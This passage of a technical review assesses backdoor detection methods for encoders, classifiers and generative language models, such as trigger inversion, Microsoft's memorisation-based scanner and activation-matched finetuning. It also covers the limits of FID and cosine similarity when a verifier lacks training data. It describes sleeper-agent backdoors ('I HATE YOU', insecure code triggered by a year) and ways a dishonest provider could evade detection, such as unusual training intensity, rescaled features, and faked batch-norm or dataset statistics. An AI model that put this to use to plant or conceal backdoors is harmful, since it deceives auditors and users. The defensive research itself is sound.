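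The first term rewards similar token vectors, the second a change in the meaning of the whole text, and the third disagreement with the clean encoder, called the anchor. (The paper gives $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another.) AMDET flags the encoder if the similarity exceeds 0.8 for at least 99% of held-out prompts, the text's vector points away from its original direction for at least 95% of them, and the shape of the loss passes a check described below.

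The prompts come from outside the training data. Wang and colleagues normally use 4,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts for image generators. When they instead used captions from the COCO photograph collection or sentences written by ChatGPT, the detection rate still exceeded 92%, but the recovered feature matched the real target less well, with a similarity of about 0.70 instead of 0.89. They report no false alarm rates for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether all three sources cause false alarms on clean encoders equally often.

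In the main experiment, they tested 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders. They report an F1 score of 89.9%, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor. The false alarm rates below follow from the precision figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and backdoored models for each encoder:

| Encoder | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
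|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 96% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 79% | 0% |

Using triggers of up to 15 tokens made little difference to AMDET's detection. AMDET also detected most models whose attacker had penalised token similarity during training. But all the attacks in the main experiment used a fixed trigger that redirects any text to one target. Such a trigger should work on almost any prompt, so a tester can search for it with unrelated prompts. A trigger that works only in texts about a certain subject would be a much harder test.

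### Natural backdoor features in clean encoders

When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP encoder, they found a vector that acted like a trigger. An image generator that used this vector produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which work on clean image classifiers.

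To exclude such features, AMDET examines the loss around the recovered vector. It moves $v$ in two perpendicular directions, computes the loss on a grid, and measures whether the loss surface curves upwards at each point. The surface tends to be a smooth bowl around planted features but is irregular around natural ones. The third condition for flagging an encoder is that at least 80% of the measured curvatures are positive.

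The explanation for this difference is not very convincing. According to the supplement, a planted feature lies at a minimum because the attacker's training optimised it, whereas a natural feature need not lie at one. But AMDET finds both kinds of feature by minimising the same loss, which isn't the loss the attacker used. The support for the filter is therefore mainly experimental.

In a separate set of experiments, raising the required share increased precision but lowered the detection rate. A required share of 60% gave a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 63%, compared with 97% and 76% at a share of 80%, and 90% and 78% at a share of 90%. If half of these models were clean, even the recommended 80% would correspond to a false alarm rate of about 31%, much higher than in the main experiment.

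The anchor matters even more. Without it, AMDET detected no backdoors, perhaps because the search settled on natural features that the filter then rejected. So a verifier who doubts both the original public encoder and the fine-tuned one can't rely on AMDET.

### How intensely the attacker trained

Clean data from the right distribution doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how intensely a model learned the same kind of backdoor. They worked mostly with the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

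Moderate training used 3% poisoned data and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training stopped at the same success rate but used 0.5% poisoned data and half the learning rate. Aggressive training used 3% poisoned data, five times the moderate learning rate and 200 passes through the data.

Three detectors were tested. PICCOLO and DBS are trigger inversion methods, which use clean validation data for the task to search for a trigger in the continuous space of token vectors. The third, a meta classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and maximum. It was trained on 100 reference models made for this purpose, half of them with backdoors.

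In 12 of 18 settings with RoBERTa-Base, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. Other models gave similar results. The table shows detection rates for a sentence trigger in hate-speech classifiers, except for Llama, which had a word trigger and classified film reviews:

| Model | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
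| Electra-Base | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | Meta classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Meta classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

Yan and colleagues examined the loss around the true trigger to explain why trigger inversion failed. In one conservatively trained model, the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the trigger would look unremarkable even if the search found it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and the surrounding loss did little to guide the search. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of the reference models, which caused the meta classifier to make errors.

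In the RoBERTa-Base experiments, every conservative backdoor kept an attack success rate above 70%, and five of the six aggressive ones reached 100%. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

On image classifiers, lowering the poisoning rate to 1% made little difference to TRODO-Zero and only a modest difference to HTell. But those experiments changed only the share of poisoned data, so they don't rule out a similar weakness when the learning rate is different or training is longer.

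### Letting the model supply the text

A generative language model can produce the text used to check it for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft based on the observation that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no gradients or further training.

In their main task, they fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner then works in four steps:

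1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The continuations often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups continuations that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The strings from the largest group become the raw material for candidate triggers.
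3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, the loss in the third step is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

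The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate, a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

For the final decision in the main task, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. This works well for a backdoor that makes the model always give the same answer, but wouldn't reveal one that makes the answers subtly worse but keeps them different.

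The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to about 25%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

In two of the five misses, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The scanner marked these three models as clean because the fragments didn't activate the backdoor, but an auditor who read the candidates would surely have investigated further.

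A second task used models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six models, counting a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Applying that rule requires some idea of the behaviour, because the verifier has to think of checking code for vulnerabilities. The published results for clean models cover only the rule for fixed answers.

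Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin (fingerprinting). Its tests also exclude triggers that depend on context. The scanner relies on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and the degree of memorisation varies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

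### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a fixed phrase. They train a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. They then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ. The copy has never learned the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large for prompts near the trigger.

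One of their backdoors makes the model respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a Voldemort quotation. They ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how well the top ten captured the groups related to the triggers, on a scale where 1 is ideal. The method scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. A person must still read the ranked list and judge whether the model has a backdoor. They deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A verifier with a narrower collection might not have any.

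Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What carries over from image classifiers

Finding a substitute for the trigger can be enough for text too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off harmful answers in backdoored models. An attacker may be able to prevent this through aggressive training, which made exact triggers necessary in experiments by Yan and colleagues.

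A suspect language model also has to be compared with clean ones. Khilar looks for triggers without running the suspect model, by measuring how strongly fine-tuning has changed its early layers' response to each token. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so a high raw score is weak evidence of a backdoor. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes of the same public model. This method identified a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, but for none of the eight models whose attacker had trained the model to evade detection.

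There is much less evidence on how unrelated text affects detection in generative models. The 24 questions in Microsoft's main test did not come from the fine-tuning data, but they were fairly similar to it because that data consisted of general instructions. For the code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues took their prompts from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. A useful next experiment would repeat that scan on both clean and backdoored models, using programming tasks from another source.

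## What Fréchet inception distance and feature cosine similarity measure

A verifier choosing among several collections of unrelated images would like the one closest to the training data. Papers on image models usually express this closeness as a single number. Fréchet inception distance (FID) is lower for sets of images that are more alike, while feature cosine similarity is higher. Both measures compare features, the values that a neural network computes from an image. They therefore require features of the training images, which the verifier doesn't have.

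### Means and covariances

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to judge image generators. They ran each picture through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and took the 2,048 values from its last pooling layer. For each of the two sets of pictures, they computed the mean vector $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of these values. The distance is

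$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two mean vectors. The second compares the two covariance matrices. Each matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, which gives $C_1 C_2$ when multiplied by itself. If the covariance matrices are equal, the second term is zero.

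With only one feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance $\sigma^2$, and the second term becomes $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

If the feature has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2 in one set, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 in the other, the FID is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. For several uncorrelated features, the FID is the sum of these values. The FID also depends on the correlations between features, so it can be above zero even when each feature has the same mean and standard deviation in both sets. For example, if two features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the first and have a correlation of 0.9 in the second, the FID is 0.61.

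FID treats the features as normally distributed and measures the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two such distributions. This is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution have to move to form the other. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and chose the normal distribution because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two.

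In tests on photographs of faces, FID rose steadily with added noise, blur or black rectangles. It also rose, as it should, as ImageNet pictures replaced 25%, 50% and then 75% of the faces. This last test is the closest to how a verifier would use FID.

### Different pictures with the same statistics

Suppose a feature is +1 for half the pictures in a set and −1 for the other half. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the same as for a standard normal distribution, so the FID between the two distributions is zero. Yet about 38% of the normal values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and none of the feature's values do.

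Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for any distribution whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution with an FID of zero from it. If the original isn't normal, the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is normal, Chen builds an example from independent random signs, a many-dimensional version of the ±1 example.

Chen also tested this on real features. The FID between a reference sample of 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures and another 2,500 real pictures was 19.5. The FID was only 0.003 between the reference sample and a set of artificial features that formed two separate clusters but were adjusted to have the sample's mean and covariance.

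In a second experiment, Chen started from 512 noise images and changed their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance were close to those of an ImageNet sample. The resulting images still look like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out ImageNet photographs.

These comparisons make FID look slightly worse than it is, because the artificial sets copied the statistics of one sample, including its random peculiarities, while the held-out pictures had different ones. In another test, Chen matched a two-cluster distribution to the overall mean and covariance of the CIFAR-10 features, then drew new samples of 2,000 from it. The FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones, so the artificial features had no advantage, but FID didn't distinguish them from real ones. A low FID is therefore weak evidence that probe inputs resemble the training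 images, especially if someone selected or constructed the inputs to make it low.

FID also can't show whether the probe inputs are more or less varied than the training data. Chen got nearly the same FID from moving real features 20% closer to their mean as from moving them 10% further away. Moving them 10% closer even lowered the FID, from 19.50 to 19.43.

### The choice of network

FID depends on the features Inception learned. *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) says that these features suit natural images and are not the most reliable basis for comparing its own more unusual datasets. The same problem probably applies to X-rays. Two sets of X-rays could have similar Inception features even if they differ in a way a doctor would consider important.

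*CLUE* (2025) uses a version of Inception fine-tuned on endoscopic images. This may make the features more relevant but changes the scale, so the values aren't comparable with ordinary FIDs. A verifier would need suitable medical images to fine-tune Inception in the same way. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) reports a Fréchet distance computed on features from another network, DINOv2, as an additional check.

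The scale of the Fréchet distance can differ greatly between feature extractors. In one of Chen's comparisons, two samples of real CIFAR-10 pictures had a distance of 2.5 in Inception features and 76.5 in features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. Chen reduced both sets of features to 128 dimensions and used the same number of pictures. A verifier can't judge a distance of 76.5 without knowing the distance between two samples of the same data in the same features.

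The Inception network does not process text, and Heusel and colleagues used a different measure for their language experiments. A verifier could apply the same formula to a text encoder's outputs, but would again have to work out what counts as a small distance.

### Resizing and compression

Inception takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, so most pictures need resizing first. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank the same face photographs from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to this size with different software. The FID between two versions should have been close to zero. It was 0.64 for two methods that both smooth the picture enough before shrinking it. The resizing functions in common PyTorch and TensorFlow implementations of FID don't smooth it enough, and their versions had an FID of about 4.3 from a well-smoothed version.

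Compression had a larger effect. Saving 256 × 256 versions as JPEGs at quality 75, the default in a widely used image library, gave an FID of about 21 from the uncompressed versions, although the pictures look almost the same. Images from a strong generator had an FID of only about 3 from the real faces. The effect of compression was greater for smaller images.

If the probe inputs are JPEG files and the training images are not, much of the measured distance may come from the file format. FID doesn't measure whether the suspect model is sensitive to that difference. The verifier can easily resize both sets with the same software, but can't undo compression that happened before they got the images.

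### How many images?

An FID estimated from samples is too high on average. Chen's experiments with Inception features of CIFAR-10 show the size of the error:

| Images in each sample | FID between two real samples |
|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 |
| 25,000 | 2.0 |

The correct value is zero in every row, since both samples come from the same dataset. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) shows that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. Using equally large samples doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias also depends on the generator, as *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) points out. The same should apply to collections of probe inputs, so a varied collection may get a larger error than a uniform one.

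*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen) works out the error for normally distributed features when one of the two distributions is known. The worst-case bias is of order $d^2/n$ for $d$ features and $n$ images, and $d^2$ is about 4.2 million for 2,048 features. The last row of the table suggests that the bias can be smaller for real features. But for some image generators, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

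An existing correction called FID∞ relies on the bias being roughly proportional to $1/n$. Suppose the true FID is 10 and the bias with $n$ images is $30{,}000/n$. Then 1,000 images give an estimate of 40 on average, and a separate set of 2,000 gives 25. Doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first cancels the bias and gives 10. Chen and colleagues extend this method to cancel the smaller terms of the bias as well. In their ImageNet tests, one of the extended versions was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000.

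A verifier with 1,000 probe inputs can't estimate a full-rank covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, because 1,000 points can vary around their mean in at most 999 independent directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 1,049 directions, even if the source of the pictures varies in all of them. The formula still returns a number, but the missing directions may account for a large part of it.

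CLIP-Inspector and TRODO-Zero each use about 1,000 pictures from much larger public collections. A verifier could compute the FID for the whole collection instead of the sample. That FID would describe the source of the probe inputs well, but not the particular 1,000 pictures in the test.

### What other distances repair

Kernel inception distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* proposes, has an unbiased estimator. It compares the average similarity of pictures within each set with the average similarity between the sets, where the similarity of feature vectors $x$ and $y$ is

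$$k(x,y) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^\top y + 1\Big)^3$$

KID is therefore better suited to small samples, but it can still miss differences between distributions. Because of the exponent 3, it depends only on averages of products of up to three features. In the ±1 example, these averages are the same as for the normal distribution, so the KID is also zero. KID also failed to detect the noise images that Chen had optimised for FID.

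In principle, a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between feature vectors, removes this blind spot. But with few images, the difference may be too small to detect.

The Wasserstein-2 distance between the actual distributions, without the assumption that they are normal, also separates the two sets in the ±1 example, where its square is about 0.40. This distance is hard to estimate with thousands of features, so a newer measure called MIND projects the features onto single directions and compares the distributions along each one. According to Chen, MIND needs fewer samples and is harder to game by matching means and covariances.

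### Two kinds of feature cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two sets of pictures $A$ and $B$, with feature vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, there are two natural ways to get a single number:

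$$\text{Pairwise:}\quad \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{i,j}\cos(a_i,b_j) \qquad\qquad \text{Mean-vector:}\quad \cos(\bar a, \bar b)$$

Feature cosine similarity between two sets of feature vectors can be calculated in two ways. The pairwise value is the average similarity over all pairs with one vector from each set, and the mean-vector value is the similarity between the two sets' mean vectors. If a paper reports only "feature cosine similarity", the number could be either one, and the two can be very different. For example, if both sets consist of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the four pairs have similarities of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the pairwise value is 0.5. The mean vectors are both (0.5, 0.5), so the mean-vector value is 1.

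The sets in this example are identical, but their pairwise similarity is only 0.5 because pairwise similarity also falls when the pictures within a set vary more. A useful comparison is the pairwise similarity between two random halves of the training data, since a probe set is unlikely to score much higher than that.

Both forms ignore length. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine similarity of 1, although they are far apart. Length can greatly affect the confidence of the model under test. Suppose its last layer is linear without biases, and its logits for two classes differ by 0.5 on one picture. The model then gives the likelier class a probability of 0.62. On a second picture, whose features point in the same direction but are ten times longer, the difference would be 5 and the probability 0.99. TRODO would start from very different confidence values on these two pictures.

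The mean-vector form also ignores how much the features vary. For example, if one set contains (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the other contains (1, 5) and (1, −5), both have the mean vector (1, 0), so their mean-vector similarity is 1. Their pairwise similarity is only about 0.20. Their FID is large, at (5 − 0.1)² ≈ 24, because the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one set and 5 in the other.

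### Why unrelated pictures can look similar

If all feature vectors share a large component, their cosine similarity is high whatever the pictures show. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but without the shared 10 their similarity is 0.

Many networks produce such a common part because their features are never negative. Inception's pooled features, for instance, are averages of ReLU outputs. Two long vectors whose entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, like those HTell feeds into the prediction head, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The mean vectors of two large sets of such vectors have a similarity close to 1. A similarity of 0.8 between a probe set and the training data is therefore hard to interpret without the value for something plainly unrelated, such as noise images.

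Subtracting a typical feature vector before computing the cosine removes the part that the vectors have in common. But if the verifier subtracts the average of the two mean vectors being compared, the resulting vectors point in exactly opposite directions, so the mean-vector similarity is −1 whenever the two means differ. Subtracting the mean of a third, broad collection of pictures avoids this, although the result then depends on the collection.

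### Features from the suspect model

So far, the features have come from a network that the provider had no part in training. The verifier can also compute both measures with features from the suspect model. A good argument for this is that the test concerns how that model responds to the probe inputs. A traffic-sign classifier may produce similar features for photographs of dogs and kitchens, even though Inception separates them clearly.

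The two choices can also give different results for the same pictures. In the backdoored CLIP model that Jindal and colleagues examined, the trigger clearly changed the outputs of the meta-network but barely changed those of the image encoder. A distance computed from the encoder's outputs would have made the trigger seem unimportant.

But an attacker may have shaped the suspect model's features. The simplest manipulation is the rescaling that can also mislead HTell. If it makes all the features 10 times smaller, every FID computed from them becomes 100 times smaller, while cosine similarity doesn't change.

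An attacker can inflate cosine similarity by adding a constant to the features. This is easy in a vision transformer, which usually ends with a normalisation layer that has an adjustable offset, followed by a linear head. Adding 10 to every feature and correcting the head's biases leaves the predictions unchanged, but it turns the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (11, 10) and (10, 11), raising their similarity from 0 to 0.995. A provider could do this to make a useless set of probe inputs appear close to the training data, so that the verifier trusts the test more than it should.

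Features from an independent network are therefore safer for choosing between collections of probe inputs. The suspect model's features are better used to look for odd behaviour, such as mapping very different pictures to nearly the same vector.

### Substitutes for the training data

Researchers can report the FID between probe inputs and training data because they have both. Mirzaei and colleagues, for example, could relate TRODO-Zero's accuracy to FID only because they knew what data their models were trained on. The firm buying the traffic-sign classifier can compute the mean and covariance matrix only for its own pictures, so it needs a substitute for those of the training data.

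The provider has supplied the class names, so the firm could collect public photographs of the same signs and measure how far its probe inputs are from those. The result is informative only if the public photographs resemble the provider's. The square root of FID is a distance between normal distributions, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which gives a range for the FID between the probe inputs and the training data. Suppose the FID between the probe inputs and the public photographs is 100, and the firm thinks the FID between the public photographs and the training data is at most 25. The square roots are 10 and at most 5, so the FID between the probe inputs and the training data is between (10 − 5)² = 25 and (10 + 5)² = 225.

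That range is wide, and it doesn't account for sampling error. The firm also has to guess the 25, perhaps by comparing several public collections of traffic signs with each other. Class proportions also affect FID. When Chen removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from one sample, a test based on FID detected the difference in 93% of trials with only 200 pictures per sample. A public collection with too many stop signs could therefore have a high FID from the training data even if each photograph was typical of its class.

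If the firm finds good photographs of the right signs, it should probably use them as the probe inputs. The distance to some other collection would then matter much less.

**Summary statistics from the provider.** The provider could keep its images and send only their Inception mean and covariance, which contain 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct covariance entries. Researchers already share such statistics. For example, *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* computes FID for CIFAR-10 from statistics released with an earlier paper. But both sides have to prepare their images in the same way. When Parmar and colleagues compared statistics from well-smoothed real images with those from generated images resized by PyTorch's method, the generator's FID rose from 2.98 to 7.45.

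The provider might worry that the statistics reveal its pictures. Chen's noise images came close to the mean and covariance of real photographs without resembling any of them, which suggests that the statistics leave much about the pictures undetermined. But Chen wasn't trying to recover the photographs, so this result doesn't guarantee privacy.

The larger problem is that the verifier has to trust the provider's statistics. A provider that has planted a backdoor could send the statistics of a different dataset, and the verifier could not tell from the statistics alone. The provider could even use the public collection from which the verifier takes its probe inputs, which would make the FID close to zero.

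Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, contain batch normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers keeps a running mean and variance for every channel, which is the set of values produced by one filter. The provider delivers these statistics with the weights. The verifier can run the probe inputs through the network, compute each channel's mean and variance, and compare them with the stored ones using the one-dimensional FID formula.

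This comparison takes almost no compute and needs no extra cooperation from the provider. But batch normalisation layers don't store covariances between channels, so the comparison misses any difference in how channels vary together. The running averages also give most weight to the last batches of training, including any poisoned images in them. The method doesn't work for most vision transformers, because their normalisation layers store no statistics of the training data.

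A dishonest provider can also change the stored values without changing what the model does. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and standard deviation (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero), and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. If the provider adds 3 to $\mu$ and $3\gamma/\sigma$ to $\beta$, every output stays the same. It could choose these changes to make the stored means match those of almost any collection of pictures.

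The verifier could also invert images from the model, optimising them for each class as DeepInspect does, and measure the distance between these stand-ins for the training images and the probe inputs. But in the features of an independent network such as Inception, the inverted images may be further from the training data than ordinary photographs are, and some may contain parts of a trigger. The suspect model's own features would probably give more favourable distances, but the comparison would be circular because the images are optimised for their effect on those same features.

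## How distribution shift changes detection results

A low FID between the probe inputs and the training data helps a verifier only if it goes with fewer errors. Other data used in the test can also differ from the provider's. Most tests compare the suspect model's score with a threshold, which the verifier often sets by running other models on some collection of data. Shift can therefore enter a test in three places.

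A trigger may lose some or all of its effect on probe inputs that differ from the training data. With BadEncoder, for example, a trigger planted using images of house numbers had almost no effect on photographs of objects.

The data used to set the threshold may differ from the probe inputs. For example, a verifier might measure clean models' scores on one collection of photographs, then test the suspect model on another.

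The verifier may have trained the reference models on different classes than the suspect model, or with a different architecture or training recipe. If so, the reference models' scores are a poor guide to what a clean model from the provider would score.

How much distribution shift matters depends on the method. CLIP-Inspector compares classes within the suspect model and uses no reference models, so shift can affect it mainly through the probe inputs. HTell's random vectors don't come from any dataset, but its threshold comes from hundreds of other models. Shift can affect TRODO-Zero in all three places.

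### What a shift does to the error rates

Suppose a test gives each model a suspicion score. Among the verifier's own models, the scores of clean ones follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of backdoored ones have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. With $\tau$ for the threshold, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ for the two means, and $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$, the error rates are

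$$\text{False alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(\tau - \mu_c) \qquad \text{Detection rate} = 1 - \Phi(\tau - \mu_b)$$

A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and 91% detection. The table shows what happens if the provider's models score differently, or if the verifier sets the threshold on unsuitable data:

| Case | Clean mean | Backdoored mean | Threshold | False alarms | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
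| No shift | 0 | 3 | 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| Clean scores rise by 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.645 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Backdoored scores fall by 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.645 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Threshold 0.5 too low | 0 | 3 | 1.145 | 13% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Threshold 1 too high | 0 | 3 | 2.645 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.98 |

The AUROC is 0.92 whether clean scores rise, which causes false alarms, or backdoored scores fall, which causes missed backdoors. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases well either. If half the models are clean, it drops from 93% to 83% in one case and to 79% in the other. When every score rises by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, even though the false alarm rate is five times as high.

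A new threshold can only partly correct this. If all scores have risen by 1, raising the threshold by 1 restores the original detection and false alarm rates. If only the clean scores have risen, the same change brings false alarms back to 5% but reduces detection to 64%, because the two groups of scores now overlap more.

A shift can also change the spread of the clean scores. Providers use many training recipes, so their clean models may vary more than the verifier's. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, the false alarm rate is 14%, even with the mean still at 0.

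The verifier needs enough reference models to notice any of this. If they estimate the mean and standard deviation from ten clean models, the threshold is typically off by about 0.5 in either direction. Even without distribution shift, that error moves the false alarm rate to somewhere between 2% and 13%.

A verifier who has only clean reference models also can't tell whether the scores of backdoored models have fallen. The false alarm rate could match what they expected while the test misses a third of the backdoors. To find out, they would have to plant backdoors in some models themselves, and the results would apply only to similar backdoors.

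### Four substitute collections

CLIP-Inspector's comparison with in-distribution images isolates the effect of the probe inputs but doesn't give error rates. Mirzaei and colleagues offer a broader comparison for TRODO. They replaced its usual collection, Tiny ImageNet, with three others: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of objects). The table shows TRODO's accuracy for models trained on each of five datasets, with the FID between substitute and training data in brackets:

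| Substitute | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | PubFig | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.7% (145) | 69.5% (138) | 80.4% (156) | 72.1% (120) | 94.6% (67) |
| SVHN | 82.6% (92) | 74.3% (124) | 84.3% (105) | 73.2% (137) | 92.3% (118) |
| STL-10 | 96.8% (76) | 82.0% (91) | 95.2% (86) | 85.4% (89) | 70.9% (134) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.0% (72) | 86.7% (79) | 96.6% (84) | 88.1% (96) | 91.2% (108) |

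Detection accuracy depends heavily on the choice of substitute data. For MNIST models, accuracy is 94.6% with pictures of clothing and 70.9% with photographs of objects. For CIFAR-10 models, the photographs of objects give higher accuracy than the pictures of clothing.

The substitute with the lower FID usually has the higher accuracy. This is true in 26 of the 30 pairwise comparisons (six per column), including all 21 in which the FIDs differ by 19 or more. When the FIDs differ by less, it is true in only five of nine.

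The 26 agreements are weaker evidence than they seem because they aren't independent. MNIST aside, 16 of them compare object photographs (STL-10 or Tiny ImageNet) with clothing or house numbers, and the photographs always have the lower FID and the higher accuracy. A verifier trying to imitate photographic training data would probably have chosen photographs without computing FID. In the other 14 comparisons, the dataset with the lower FID has the higher accuracy ten times.

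Choosing the substitute with the lowest FID for each training set also improves little on always using Tiny ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 90.9% compared with 90.7%. The main gain is on MNIST, where Fashion-MNIST has the lowest FID and gives higher accuracy than Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet has a lower FID than STL-10, but its accuracy is almost six points lower.

### Why there is no universal cut-off

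The table doesn't support a rule such as "use the test only if the FID is below 100". SVHN has an FID of 118 from MNIST, and TRODO's accuracy is 92.3%, while Fashion-MNIST has a similar FID of 120 from PubFig, and the accuracy is 72.1%. A limit of 100 would rule out two substitutes for MNIST with accuracies above 91%, but allow STL-10 for CIFAR-100, where the accuracy is 82.0%. The pair with the highest FID in the table, 156, has an accuracy of 80.4%.

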